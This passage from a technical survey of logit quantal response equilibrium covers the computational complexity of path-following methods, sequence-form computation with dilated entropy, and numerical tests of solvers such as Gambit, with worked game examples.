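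*The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) extends this result to games. The method starts with a game in which each player earns 1 for one particular strategy and 0 for any other, and gradually blends in the payoffs of the game to be solved. In the paper's construction, the target game includes a simulated switch. As the blend changes, the switch moves from off to on in equilibrium, while the other probabilities trace out the line. Finding the equilibrium this process reaches is PSPACE-complete, even with two players.

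Their theorems cover these methods:

- the linear tracing procedure of Harsanyi and Selten, from the simple starting game just described;
- the algorithms of Herings and van den Elzen, Herings and Peeters, and van den Elzen and Talman, starting from uniform beliefs or uniform play;
- the Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games, whichever of its possible starting points it uses.

The logit path is not among them, and its hardness does not follow from theirs, because the tracing procedure and the logit path can select different equilibria, as in the coordination game with payoffs of 3, 3 and 8, 1. A hardness proof for the logit path would need games whose principal branch follows a given line from start to finish.

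Goldberg and colleagues suggest that PSPACE-completeness is a general feature of path-following methods, but they identify an obstacle to proving it. A reduction from one problem to another can preserve all the ends of the lines while changing which ends are connected. In two dimensions, for instance, the standard way of handling two crossing lines reconnects them differently. This doesn't matter if any end is a valid solution, but it invalidates a proof about the end of one particular line. PSPACE-hardness of the logit selection is therefore a reasonable conjecture, but these theorems do not prove it.

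They also show that a linear tracing path can reverse direction exponentially many times, with the weight on the target game alternating between less than a quarter and more than three quarters. The principal branch reversed twice in the modified Prisoner's Dilemma. The theorem gives little reason to expect logit paths to be well behaved in every large game, though it doesn't establish that they can be as bad as tracing paths.

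In nondegenerate games, every Nash equilibrium has index +1 or −1, and there is one more equilibrium with index +1 than with index −1. In the stag hunt, the two pure equilibria have index +1 and the mixed one has index −1. The principal branch ends at an equilibrium with index +1, while any other curve that extends to infinite λ connects an equilibrium with index +1 to one with index −1. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) shows that finding an equilibrium with positive index is complete for PPADS, a class that contains PPAD and in which the task is to find the end of a line, with the start of another line not counting as a solution. Following the logit path to its end finds an equilibrium with positive index, so it is at least as hard as this problem.

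### Further branches and refinements

An analyst may also want to know whether a game has equilibria away from the principal branch. Tracing that branch can't settle this, and the other curves have no known starting point. A game may have only one equilibrium, and the encyclopedia article *PPAD (complexity)* notes that deciding whether a second Nash equilibrium exists is NP-complete. A procedure that efficiently found every Nash equilibrium by locating every branch would solve this problem, though even a complete list of branches can miss Nash equilibria that are not limits of logit QREs. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, there is no efficient general way to look for a better outcome than the one the path selects.

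Requiring a refinement of Nash equilibrium often does not make an equilibrium harder to compute. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, by Kousha Etessami, considers extensive-form games with perfect recall and at least three players. In these games, a profile in which no player can gain much by deviating may be far from any equilibrium, so Etessami looks for a profile within a given distance of one. Finding such a profile for a sequential equilibrium, or for several kinds of perfect equilibrium, is exactly as hard as finding one for a Nash equilibrium of a three-player normal-form game. Computing versions of perfect and quasi-perfect equilibrium that allow small gains from deviating is PPAD-complete.

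The limits of agent QREs are sequential equilibria, and Etessami's result implies that finding some sequential equilibrium is no harder than finding some Nash equilibrium. The result doesn't cover finding the one that the principal branch selects. Some other refinements are harder to compute. In a proper equilibrium, players are far less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff than mistakes that lose them less, and *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) shows that computing one is NP-hard in a class of two-player games whose strategies are the corners of a polytope.

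### Committing to a strategy against a logit player

Milec and colleagues study quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a fully rational leader announces a strategy and a follower who learns it replies by the logit rule. The leader chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff, given the follower's predictable mistakes. In an extensive-form game, their follower makes a noisy choice at each information set, but weights the payoffs there by the probability that chance and the leader make the moves needed to reach it, which agent QRE doesn't do.

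Computing the leader's best strategy is NP-hard even in zero-sum game trees. The proof is by reduction from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

In the game, chance selects a number from the list and the leader assigns it to one of two piles. The follower names a pile without seeing the number or where it went, and the leader wins the number if it is in that pile. Because the game is zero-sum, the follower prefers to name the pile with the smaller expected sum, and a logit follower does so more than half the time. The leader earns the most when the expected sums are equal and the follower names each pile half the time.

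In the game so far, the leader could balance the piles by tossing a coin for every number. Milec and colleagues prevent this by also using each assignment in a side game, where the leader does best with either of two uneven mixes, such as 10–90 and 90–10, and worse with 50–50. If the leader uses one mix for some numbers and the reverse for the rest, the piles have equal expected sums only when the two groups have equal sums. The leader can therefore achieve the maximum in both parts of the game only if the partition problem has a solution.

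The side game works because the follower makes mistakes. Against a fully rational follower in a zero-sum game, the leader's payoff is the lowest of several quantities, each linear in the leader's mixed strategy, so it can't have two separate peaks with a dip between them. The best commitment is then a Nash equilibrium strategy, which linear programming finds efficiently. Against a logit follower, the payoff can have several peaks, and Milec and colleagues give an example with three in which the leader has only two actions. Finding the best commitment against a noisy follower is thus harder than finding it against a rational one, and harder than computing the logit QRE, in which both players are noisy.

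### What the results leave open for ordinary games

All of these hardness results are conditional. P versus NP was still unsolved as of 28 November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). If P equalled NP, every problem in PPAD would have an efficient solution. However, a proof that P and NP differ would not show that PPAD is hard, since PPAD problems might be easy even if NP-complete problems are hard. Part of the evidence that PPAD is hard comes from cryptography, where researchers have shown that it is hard if certain encryption-related problems are. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several such results, including one from 2026.

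In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) still take as given that Nash equilibria cannot be computed efficiently unless P = PPAD. In *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria*, Hansen and Nie (2026) show that finding a two-player equilibrium in which every best reply has positive probability is in PPAD.

Economists object that a prediction nobody can compute is hard to believe. As Daskalakis and colleagues write, "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." Biggar and colleagues give a reason to doubt the common reply that players will eventually reach equilibrium by learning. They point out that no known adjustment rule is both easy to compute at every step and certain to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point, and they conjecture that such a rule could exist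 only if P = PPAD. This counts against reading the logit path as a learning process that always runs to its end. It is a much weaker objection to logit QRE at the low values of λ where the equilibrium is unique and can be found in a few rounds of replies.

Worst-case hardness is also weak evidence that any particular game is hard to solve. The proofs use games with circuits built into their payoffs, and few games of interest to economists have this structure. However, the hardness persists when the payoffs are slightly randomised. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) shows that no algorithm is efficient on the randomised versions of every two-player game, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of PPAD efficiently. But adding a little noise to a game's payoffs doesn't make the game typical, and Daskalakis and colleagues describe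 the Lemke–Howson algorithm as apparently efficient in practice, despite its exponential worst case.

Complexity theory also describes how the computation required grows with the size of the game, which hardly matters for a payoff table with two or three strategies per player. Turocy reports that estimating λ by following the logit curve works very well for small games, but warns that the underlying fixed-point problem is computationally difficult. Numerical tests are needed to show how large a game can be before that difficulty becomes noticeable.

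## Computing with sequences of moves instead of whole strategies

In the thirty-card game, logit QRE with noise over plans assigns a probability to each of more than a billion plans. But the plans are built from only 60 moves, and the probabilities of those moves are enough to compute the equilibrium exactly.

### Sequences and realization plans

A sequence is the list of a player's own moves on the way to some point in the tree. In matching pennies with the option of staying out, the row player has five sequences: the empty one, "Out", "In", "In, U" and "In, D". Under perfect recall, only one of a player's sequences leads to each of that player's information sets. A player therefore has one sequence for every action at every information set, plus the empty one.

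A realization plan ρ gives the probability that the player makes each sequence of moves, provided that chance and the other players let play get that far. Write ρ(I) for the probability of the sequence that leads to information set I, and ρ(I, a) for the probability of that sequence followed by action a. The empty sequence has probability 1, no probability is negative, and at every information set

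Σ ρ(I, a) = ρ(I),

where the sum runs over the actions at I. This is called a flow constraint, because the probability that flows into an information set must flow out through its actions.

A mixed strategy's realization plan gives each sequence the total probability of the plans that contain it. If row puts probability 1/2 on "Out", 1/3 on "In, U" and 1/6 on "In, D", then "Out" and "In" each have a realization probability of 1/2, while "In, U" has 1/3 and "In, D" has 1/6. Conversely, Hou, Cao and Dang (2025) prove in *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* that every realization plan comes from some mixed strategy. If all the realization probabilities are positive, one such strategy draws the action at each information set I independently, choosing a with probability ρ(I, a)/ρ(I). Other mixed strategies may have the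 same realization plan, but they all give every player the same expected payoff.

The probability of any ending is the product of the chance probabilities and of each player's realization probability for the moves on that route. If the other players' strategies are fixed, a player's expected payoff is therefore

Σ ρ(I, a) g(I, a),

plus a constant for any endings that come before the player has moved. Here g(I, a) covers the endings at which a was the player's last move. It adds up their payoffs, each multiplied by the probability that chance and the others make their moves on that route. The expression is linear in ρ. In terms of behaviour strategies it would contain products of the player's own probabilities, such as the probability of In times the probability of U after In, and would be much harder to maximise.

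The idea goes back to a 1962 paper by Romanovskii, and Bernhard von Stengel developed it into the sequence form in 1996. A player can have far fewer sequences than plans. For example, *What game are we playing?* uses a poker game in which each player gets one card and has two possible decisions for each card. With thirteen cards, the second player has about 67 million plans but only 52 nonempty sequences.

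### The entropy of a mixed strategy

The logit response maximises expected payoff plus 1/λ times the entropy of the mixed strategy. The realization plan is enough to compute the payoff, so the remaining question is whether it is also enough to compute the entropy.

Suppose that the player draws actions independently at different information sets, and let β(a | I) = ρ(I, a)/ρ(I). The probability of a plan is then the product of β(a | I) over the actions it names, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. In the reduced normal form, a plan names an action at I only if it also includes the moves that lead to I. The total probability of the plans that name a at I is therefore ρ(I, a). Averaging the negative logarithm over all plans gives

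H = −Σ ρ(I, a) log β(a | I) = Σ ρ(I) H(I),

where H(I) is the entropy of the choice at I. The right-hand side is the dilated entropy of the realization plan. It counts the entropy at each information set in proportion to the probability that the player's own moves lead there.

In the example with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the entropy of the three plans is 1.011. The choice between Out and In has entropy 0.693, and the choice between U and D has entropy 0.637 with a weight of 1/2, so the total is again 1.011.

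The entropy of a mixed strategy depends on whether the player's choices at different information sets are independent. Suppose a player sees one of two cards and chooses actions *a* and *b* with equal probability after either one. If the player tosses one coin to choose between "always *a*" and "always *b*", the mixed strategy has entropy log 2. If the player tosses a separate coin for each card, it has entropy 2 log 2, although the realization plan is the same.

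In general, let π be the independent mixed strategy for a given realization plan, and x any other mixed strategy with the same realization plan. The average of −log π(s) over plans s drawn from x depends only on the realization plan, so it equals the entropy of π. By Gibbs' inequality, a standard result in information theory, this average is greater than the entropy of x. All mixed strategies with the same realization plan earn the same payoff, so a logit player always uses the independent one. The logit response is therefore the realization plan that maximises

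Σ ρ(I, a) g(I, a) + (1/λ) Σ ρ(I) H(I).

Nothing in this problem requires a list of the plans.

### Working backward

If the player has no more moves after information set I, the term for I in the objective is ρ(I) times a sum. The sum is the average of g(I, a) under the player's choice probabilities at I, plus 1/λ times the entropy of those probabilities. The best choice at I does not depend on ρ(I), so the sum can be maximised separately. The logit rule attains the maximum, which is (1/λ) log Σ exp(λg(I, a)).

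This maximum can now be added to the payoff of the move that leads to I, and the same step repeated one level up. Let w(I, a) be g(I, a) plus the values of all the player's information sets that could come next after a. Then

V(I) = (1/λ) log Σ exp(λw(I, a)) and β(a | I) = exp(λw(I, a)) / exp(λV(I)).

One backward pass computes all the values V. One forward pass then multiplies the choice probabilities along each sequence to get the realization plan. This is the nested-logit formula of Ling and colleagues with every noise level equal to 1/λ.

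The Out/In game in which Out and a pay 1 and b pays 0 is a quick check. At λ = 1,

value after In = log(e + 1) = 1.313,

probability of Out = e/(e + exp(1.313)) = e/(2e + 1) = 0.42,

which is the figure that comes from listing the three plans.

The recursion is fast because it adds exponentials over the actions at an information set and multiplies across information sets that the player must plan for together. With thirty cards, the denominator of the logit rule has 2³⁰ terms, one for each plan. But a plan's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the separate cards, so the denominator factors into a product of thirty sums, each with two terms.

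The method also reproduces the defects of noise over plans. With ten equally likely cards after In and a payoff of 1 everywhere, each card's information set has the value 0.1 + (log 2)/λ. The odds of In against Out are therefore still 1,024 to 1.

In equilibrium, each player's realization plan is the logit response to the others' plans. In matching pennies with the option of staying out, suppose column plays L with probability q. Row's values of g are 1 for "Out", 4q for "In, U" and 1 − q for "In, D". Column's payoff from L minus its payoff from R equals row's realization probability of "In, D" minus that of "In, U". At λ = 1, the two players' plans are logit responses to each other when q ≈ 0.413, and the value of row's second information set is then 1.95. Row plays "Out" 28 per cent of the time, "In, U" 54 per cent and "In, D" 18 per cent.

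### Two-player zero-sum games

Chun Kai Ling, Fei Fang and Zico Kolter proved the equivalence for two-player zero-sum games in *What game are we playing?* (2018). They fixed λ at 1, which loses no generality because one can rescale the payoffs instead. Their proof converts the sequence form into the reduced normal form step by step. Each step takes a move after which the player has only final decisions left and replaces those decisions with a single choice among all their combinations. This doesn't change the solution, because independent choices maximise entropy. Repeating the step from the bottom of the tree upward leaves a single choice among complete plans.

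In a zero-sum game, the two players' problems combine into one min–max problem with a unique solution, just as they do for a payoff table. Ling, Fang and Kolter solved it with a primal-dual Newton method. The unknowns are the two realization plans and a multiplier for each flow constraint, which measures the value of reaching the constraint's information set. Each step linearizes the optimality conditions and solves for all the unknowns. With four cards in the poker game, each player has 16 nonempty sequences and 8 information sets, so each step solves 48 linear equations. The full normal form's payoff table would have 65,536 cells.

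Solving a linear system at every step is slow in large trees. In 2019, Ling and colleagues avoided this with a method that only computes the players' responses to each other. In each round, one player responds to the other's current plan, with a penalty for moving far from their own previous plan. The other player then responds to an extrapolated version of the first player's plan, obtained by applying the first player's latest change a second time. The penalty uses dilated entropy, so each response still takes only one backward and one forward pass through the tree. This method was often more than ten times faster than Newton's method.

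Some fast algorithms for zero-sum game trees already used dilated entropy, but only to make the problem smoother. *What game are we playing?* points out that, under certain conditions, one of these algorithms converges to the same Nash equilibrium as logit QRE over plans, so smoothing chosen for speed also selects an equilibrium.

### Any finite number of players

*Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, April 2026) extended the method to games with perfect recall and any finite number of players. The current version is *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, by Yuqing Hou, Yiyin Cao, Chuangyin Dang and Wang. It treats a more general equilibrium that includes standard logit QRE as a special case.

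For the standard case, each player maximises

(1 − t) × expected payoff + t × dilated entropy,

given the other players' realization plans. Dividing by t shows that this is the logit problem with λ = (1 − t)/t. At t = 1 payoffs have no influence, at t = 1/2 the rationality parameter is 1, and as t approaches 0 it goes to infinity. The path therefore covers a finite range of t instead of an infinite range of λ.

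Hou proves that, for every λ, each equilibrium of this regularised game gives a logit QRE of the reduced normal form, and vice versa. The proof works backward to show that the multipliers on the flow constraints are the log-sum-exp values (scaled by t), then forward to show that each sequence has the combined logit probability of the plans that contain it. The proof does not require zero-sum payoffs, because it derives each player's response with everyone else's play held fixed.

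Outside two-player zero-sum games, the computation follows a curve of solutions to the equations. At each step, it predicts the next point from the curve's direction, then corrects that point until the equations hold again.

The first is a small random change to the equations, of size t(1 − t)α. For almost every small α, the solutions from the starting point form a smooth curve that leads to a Nash equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey's result excluded a negligible set of games, whereas this one excludes a negligible set of values of α, so the method can run on any game. The change vanishes at both ends of the path, but it can still affect which equilibrium the path reaches. If two players each earn 1 for choosing different options, the standard curve splits at λ = 2. A random α then pushes the computation towards one of the two pure equilibria, and which one depends on α rather than on the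 game.

The second device handles very small probabilities. At high λ, a bad sequence may have a probability of exp(−1,000), which an ordinary computer rounds to zero, leaving its logarithm undefined. The method instead represents each realization probability as exp(1 − 1/y), so exp(−1,000) corresponds to y ≈ 0.001. A further change of variables keeps y positive without a separate constraint.

There is also a choice of how to write the entropy. By the flow constraints, dilated entropy equals

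−Σ (1 − m(s)) ρ(s) log ρ(s),

where s runs over the nonempty sequences and m(s) is the number of information sets that could come next. In the Out/In game, m is 1 for "In", so that term disappears and the ordinary entropy of the three plans remains. If ten cards could follow In, its weight would be −9, but the whole expression would still be concave. Both ways of writing the entropy define the same path, though they behave differently in numerical tests.

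### Choosing where to start

The standard path starts from the uniform distribution over plans in the reduced normal form, which gives Out a probability of 1/3. Hou allows any starting point at which every sequence has positive probability. If π⁰ is the mixed strategy at the start, the response rule becomes

probability of plan s ∝ π⁰(s) exp(λu(s)).

At λ = 0 the player uses π⁰. In the sequence form, the entropy is then measured relative to the starting plan, and the recursion becomes

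V(I) = (1/λ) log Σ β⁰(a | I) exp(λw(I, a)),

where β⁰ gives the choice probabilities at the start.

If a player starts by choosing evenly at each information set, the value is the log of an average of exponentials instead of the log of a sum, so extra options no longer make In more attractive just because there are more of them. In the game with ten cards and a payoff of 1 everywhere, In is worth exactly 1 and Out has a probability of 1/2 at every λ. This start gives the same predictions as the full normal form, where the repeated "Out" plans offset the extra options after In. The predictions can differ from those of agent QRE. In the game where b has a payoff of 0, Out has a probability of 0.59 at λ = 1, compared with 0.57 under agent QRE.

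The starting point can also determine the selected equilibrium. If both stag hunters start by choosing hare with probability p₀, the equilibrium condition is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = λ(4p − 1) + ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)).

At p = 1/4 the term with λ disappears, so the path cannot cross that value. It ends with both hunters choosing hare if p₀ is above 1/4 and stag if it is below. Giving stag four names had the same effect as setting p₀ = 1/5. More generally, a path that starts close enough to a strict equilibrium ends there, because the rule only adds probability to strategies that are already best.

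This is useful for finding several equilibria, but it weakens the claim that logit QRE selects one. Hou's numerical examples use random starting points, so the Nash equilibria they reach need not be the limiting equilibrium of the principal branch. Treating one of them as the selected equilibrium would require a reason to choose its starting point, such as data on how inexperienced people play.

### Adding mistakes to reach perfect equilibria

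Standard logit QRE can lead to a weakly dominated strategy, as in the earlier game where U beats D only if the column player plays R by mistake. The current version of Hou's paper prevents this by having each player respond to a perturbed version of the others' plans, whose extra mistakes vanish more slowly than the logit ones.

If row acts as if column played R with probability 1/√λ, the advantage of U is 1/√λ. The log-odds of U over D are λ times this advantage, or √λ, which still goes to infinity as λ grows. At λ = 100, row plays D less than once in 20,000 times. The probability of D also goes to zero for any other perceived probability of R that falls more slowly than 1/λ. If an advantage depends on two opponents making mistakes at once, the product of the perceived probabilities of those mistakes has to fall more slowly than 1/λ.

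Hou, Cao, Dang and Wang prove that the limits of their path are normal-form perfect. The size of the extra mistakes depends on a parameter ε₀. If the starting profile is uniform, the perturbed equilibrium becomes the standard logit QRE as ε₀ goes to zero.

The limiting equilibrium depends on whether ε₀ goes to zero before or after λ goes to infinity. As λ grows, row's probability of playing D goes to zero for any fixed positive ε₀, but to one half when ε₀ is zero. A very small ε₀ therefore gives a good approximation to standard logit QRE at moderate λ, but not necessarily to its limiting equilibrium.

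### A three-player example

Hou illustrates the method with a game from a 1975 paper by Reinhard Selten. Player 1 chooses Left or Right. After Left, player 2 can stop the game, with payoffs of 1, 3 and 0 for players 1, 2 and 3, or continue. If player 2 continues, player 1 can stop, with payoffs of 2, 0 and 0, or pass the move to player 3. After Right, the move goes directly to player 3.

Player 3 chooses left or right without knowing which route play took. After player 1's initial Right, the payoffs are 0, 0, 0 for left and 3, 0, 3 for right. On the longer route they are 0, 0, 5 for left and 4, 4, 0 for right.

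Player 1 has three plans: "Right", "Left, stop" and "Left, pass". The sequence form has four nonempty sequences for this player, so it saves nothing in a game this small. There are three families of Nash equilibria:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Stops with probability at least 1/3 | right | 3, 0, 3 |
| Left, then any mix of stop and pass | Stops | left with probability at least 2/3 | 1, 3, 0 |
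| "Right" 25/49, "Left, pass" 24/49 | Stops with probability 3/8 | left with probability 1/4 | 9/4, 72/49, 75/49 |

(Hou gives player 2's payoff in the last row as 6/7, but the payoffs of the game imply 72/49.)

Hou's plotted path for this game starts from a random point. The standard path, starting from uniform play over plans, runs as follows:

| λ | Player 1: "Right" | Player 2 stops | Player 3: left |
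|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| ∞ | 0.51 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

It ends at the mixed equilibrium. At first, play seems to approach the equilibria in which player 1 chooses Right and player 3 chooses right. But as player 3 chooses left less often, player 2 has more to gain by continuing, because player 1 usually passes. That makes "Left, pass" attractive to player 1. Players 1 and 3 each end up with a payoff below the 3 they would earn in the first family.

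Logit QREs close to the first family exist only when λ is above about 11, and they lie on a separate curve. A path can end in the first family if it begins from another starting point, with player 1 choosing "Right" 90 per cent of the time and dividing the rest evenly, player 2 stopping 90 per cent of the time, and player 3 choosing right 90 per cent of the time. Player 2 still stops 90 per cent of the time in the limit, because that choice hardly affects player 2's payoff once player 1 almost always chooses "Right".

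Each family contains at least one normal-form perfect equilibrium, so requiring perfection wouldn't single out one family. But it would rule out the equilibria in the second family where player 1 plans to pass with positive probability, because if player 2 continued by mistake, player 1 would earn 2 by stopping and at most 4/3 by passing.

The kind of extra mistake also matters. Near the first family, player 2 prefers to stop only if the mistake "Left, stop" is more than a third as common as "Left, pass". If it is rarer than that, player 2 prefers to continue, and player 1 then does better by switching away from Right.

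### What the compact form leaves unchanged

With three or more players, the payoff of a sequence contains products of the other players' probabilities, so the equations are nonlinear even without the entropy terms. In two-player zero-sum games without noise, the sequence form makes it possible to find a Nash equilibrium by solving a linear program.

The sequence form also doesn't fundamentally shorten the path. Each logit QRE over plans corresponds to exactly one equilibrium of the regularised game at the same λ, so the principal branch has the same turning points in both descriptions, and an algorithm that uses sequences has to follow every reversal. Each step takes much less computation, but there may still be many steps. In Hou's tests, the method failed more often as the three-player trees grew deeper.

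The number of unknowns grows in proportion to the number of actions and information sets, but a Newton correction still has to solve for all of them together. If the linear system has no structure to exploit, doubling the number of unknowns makes that step take about eight times as much computation. In a game such as full-scale poker, the tree is so large that even one number per sequence can be too many.

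## Numerical tests of path-following algorithms

Turocy published a procedure for tracing the principal branch of normal-form games in 2005 and one for agent QRE in 2010. Both use the standard predictor-corrector method from numerical analysis. *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium*, an online guide, describes this method as far more reliable than applying the logit rule repeatedly.

### Predicting and correcting

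From a point on the curve, the algorithm finds the tangent, takes a step along it, and then uses Newton's method to return to the curve.

In the stag hunt, for example, the log-odds of hare must equal λ(4p − 1), where p is the probability of hare. Both λ and the log-odds start at zero and rise at the same rate along the tangent. A step of length 0.71 therefore predicts λ = 0.5 and log-odds of 0.5, which means p = 0.62. At these values, λ(4p − 1) is 0.74, so the two sides of the equation differ by 0.24. Newton's method replaces the equation with a straight-line approximation and moves to the nearest point that satisfies it, λ = 0.354 and p = 0.635, which reduces the difference to 0.007. A second correction gives λ = 0.358 and p = 0.634, with a difference of less than 0.00001, and the algorithm computes a new tangent there.

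The corrections changed λ as well as p because correcting only p at fixed λ fails at a turning point. In the stag hunt, Newton's method at fixed λ divides by 1 − 4λp(1 − p), which is zero where the second curve turns, at λ ≈ 3.59. Measuring progress by arc length, the distance travelled along the curve, avoids this problem. The tangent at a turning point has no λ component, so the next step changes only the probabilities, and λ then starts to move the other way. A program can therefore follow the principal branch of the modified Prisoner's Dilemma through both of its turning points.

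The step length has to adapt to how well Newton's method converges. If it converges quickly, the algorithm tries a longer step next time, and if it converges slowly or fails, a shorter one. Even with this rule, long steps are risky where two curves pass close together, because a prediction can land nearer to the wrong curve, and Newton's method will then converge to that curve without any sign of an error.

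Bland and Turocy contrast this method with the sample code in a 2016 book by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey. That code minimises the sum of squared differences between players' beliefs and the logit responses to them. The minimum is at the equilibrium, but squaring the differences roughly squares the condition number, a measure of how much a calculation magnifies small errors. With a condition number of a million, solving the equations directly loses about six of the sixteen digits a computer stores, while the minimisation loses about twelve.

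### Why the programs use log-probabilities

At high λ, the probabilities of bad strategies round to zero, but their logarithms can still be stored as large negative numbers. Using log-probabilities also prevents a step from making a probability negative.

A further advantage is that the curve is straighter. If a player's payoffs were fixed, the log-odds between any two strategies would be exactly proportional to λ, so a prediction along the tangent would get every ratio of probabilities right, however long the step. Only their sum would be wrong. Take two strategies that pay 1 and 0, and step from λ = 0 to λ = 1. The predicted probabilities are 0.824 and 0.303, which have the correct odds of e to 1 but add up to 1.128. One Newton correction brings the sum to 1.007 and a second to 1.00002. (Bland and Turocy say that the first correction is exact, which is slightly too strong.)

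In a real game, the payoffs change along the curve because the other players' behaviour changes. The tangent accounts for this but assumes the change will continue at its current rate. The algorithm therefore needs short steps where play is shifting quickly. Near the end, only λ and the log-probabilities of bad strategies are still changing, so it can take very long steps. It also must, because the curve is infinitely long in these coordinates.

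### The cost of one step

Both the tangent and the corrections require the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every equation with respect to every unknown. It includes the effect of each strategy's probability on the expected payoff of every other player's strategies. According to Bland and Turocy, experience with Gambit shows that computing expected payoffs accounts for most of the running time, rather than the number of steps or the linear algebra.

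In a game with five players and ten strategies each, computing the expected payoffs and their derivatives takes far more operations than the linear algebra. There are 100,000 combinations of strategies. The expected payoffs take about 500,000 terms to compute, and their derivatives about two million, because each of the 20 ordered pairs of players requires a pass through all the combinations. Solving the resulting system of about 50 linear equations takes only around 80,000 operations. A sixth player with ten strategies would raise the count for the derivatives to 30 million, but the count for the linear equations to only about 140,000. With only two players, each derivative comes directly from one cell of the payoff table, so the linear algebra takes longer when the table is large.

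Logit players give every strategy some probability, so a general-purpose program has to include every combination of strategies, but a program written for a particular game can often skip some. In an all-pay auction with two bidders, both pay their bids and the higher bid wins. Raising a bid by one increment changes the chance of winning only through the probability that the rival bids either the old or the new amount. With 100 possible bids, each equation depends on two of the rival's probabilities instead of all 100. Koller and co-authors (2011) used the same idea in an older path-following method for Nash equilibrium, which computes the Jacobian quickly when each player's payoff depends on only a few other players.

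Bland (2026), in *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation*, offers an alternative that approximates equilibria by simulation and can also handle games with several equilibria.

### Gambit's solver

Gambit's logit solver follows Turocy's two procedures. Its first step has an arc length of 0.03, and by default each later step can be at most 10 per cent longer or shorter than the one before. Even so, if every step grows by 10 per cent, about 160 steps are enough to take λ from zero to a million. A user can also request the equilibrium at a particular λ, which the program will compute accurately as it follows the path.

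For a game tree, the solver computes agent QRE unless the user selects noise over plans. The documentation includes a run with noise over plans on a small game published by Reinhard Selten in 1975. Player 1 can stop the game and earn 1. Otherwise player 2 can stop, with payoffs (0, 2), player 1's listed first, or return the move to player 1, who then chooses between (0, 3) and (2, 0). Player 1 would choose (2, 0), so player 2 should stop. But in the last line of the printed output, at λ ≈ 1.08 million, player 1 stops immediately and player 2 plans to stop with probability 0.500011. The incumbent in the earlier entry game also ended up planning to fight half the time. With agent QRE, player 2's probability of stopping would go to 1.

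For games with private information, Gambit can also compute a version of logit equilibrium in which every type of player responds with the same λ. If the noise applied to plans instead, a type that occurs with probability 0.1 would respond with only a tenth of that λ, which is the problem that arose earlier with rare cards.

The solver stops when no player's regret, the most that player could gain by changing strategy, exceeds 10⁻⁸ of the range of payoffs in the game. This is a sensible test for a Nash equilibrium, but it barely constrains play at information sets that are almost never reached. Suppose Out had a payoff of 2 instead of 1 in matching pennies with the option of staying out. Row would then almost never enter, so mistakes after entry would have almost no effect on expected payoffs. If the rule were applied literally to agent QRE, the solver would stop at λ ≈ 14, where Row would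 still play U 55 per cent of the time after entering instead of 50. Gambit's *Agent and standard notions of extensive form games* distinguishes a player's overall regret from regret at a single information set.

An information set can also be impossible to reach because a chance move that leads to it has probability zero. Bayes' rule then gives no beliefs at any λ, so Gambit assumes that all positions in the set are equally likely. A different convention could change the prediction at that information set.

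Since version 17, Gambit has also reported points where the curve splits. It gets past such a point by adding a small perturbation that breaks the symmetry, and it reports when it switches the perturbation on and off. Users should check these reports before calling the result the game's limiting equilibrium, because the theory doesn't select a branch at a split.

### Accuracy on two small games

Cao and Dang tested Gambit 16.2.1 and their own implementation of Turocy's 2010 equations on two small game trees, each with a unique sequential equilibrium. In each equilibrium, player 1's first move avoids one part of the tree, where players 1 and 2 would each mix between two actions. The table shows the probability of one of these actions for each player.

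| | Game 1, player 1 | Game 1, player 2 | Game 2, player 1 | Game 2, player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.285714 | 0.125000 | 0.666667 | 0.666667 |
| Gambit 16.2.1 | 0.284830 | 0.125367 | 0.666252 | 0.667079 |
| Turocy's equations | 0.284789 | 0.125384 | 0.665893 | 0.667433 |
| Cao and Dang's method | 0.285710 | 0.125000 | 0.666654 | 0.666660 |

Cao and Dang conclude that the two existing programs have difficulty converging with the desired accuracy. Judging by their numbers, the programs seem instead to have stopped at a moderate λ. Near a mixed equilibrium the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/λ, so we can calculate λ from the error. In game 1, player 2's exact odds are 7 to 1, so the payoff advantage of the more likely action must be (log 7)/λ. Player 1's error creates that advantage. If the payoffs are the smallest whole numbers consistent with the exact solution, the advantage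 is seven times the error, which gives λ ≈ 314 for Gambit. Player 2's error gives 312. The same calculation for Turocy's equations gives values within two of 300 for all four errors across both games. For Gambit in game 2 it gives about 560.

The outputs counted as errors therefore appear to be correct points on the right curve. Cao and Dang ran their own method until its path parameter fell below 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to λ of about 100,000, so the table compares the programs at very different values of λ. Still, someone who needs the equilibrium strategies in every part of the tree can't assume that the default output is accurate to more than about three decimal places where play is mixed.

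Cao and Dang also timed two versions of their method on random games, ten for each setting. For three players, the faster version took 36 seconds on average with 2, 10 and 10 actions at each information set, and 189 seconds with 2, 25 and 25. With seven players it took 37 minutes on average and well over two hours in the slowest case. Some of the reported average step counts are possible for nine runs but not for ten, so a few runs may be missing. They did not time Gambit on these games.

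### Random game trees

Hou and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the sequence form helps. They compared three programs that all use predictor-corrector steps and in theory trace the same path. Two use the sequence form, one with dilated entropy and the other with the equivalent weighted sum of ordinary entropy terms. The third works with complete plans.

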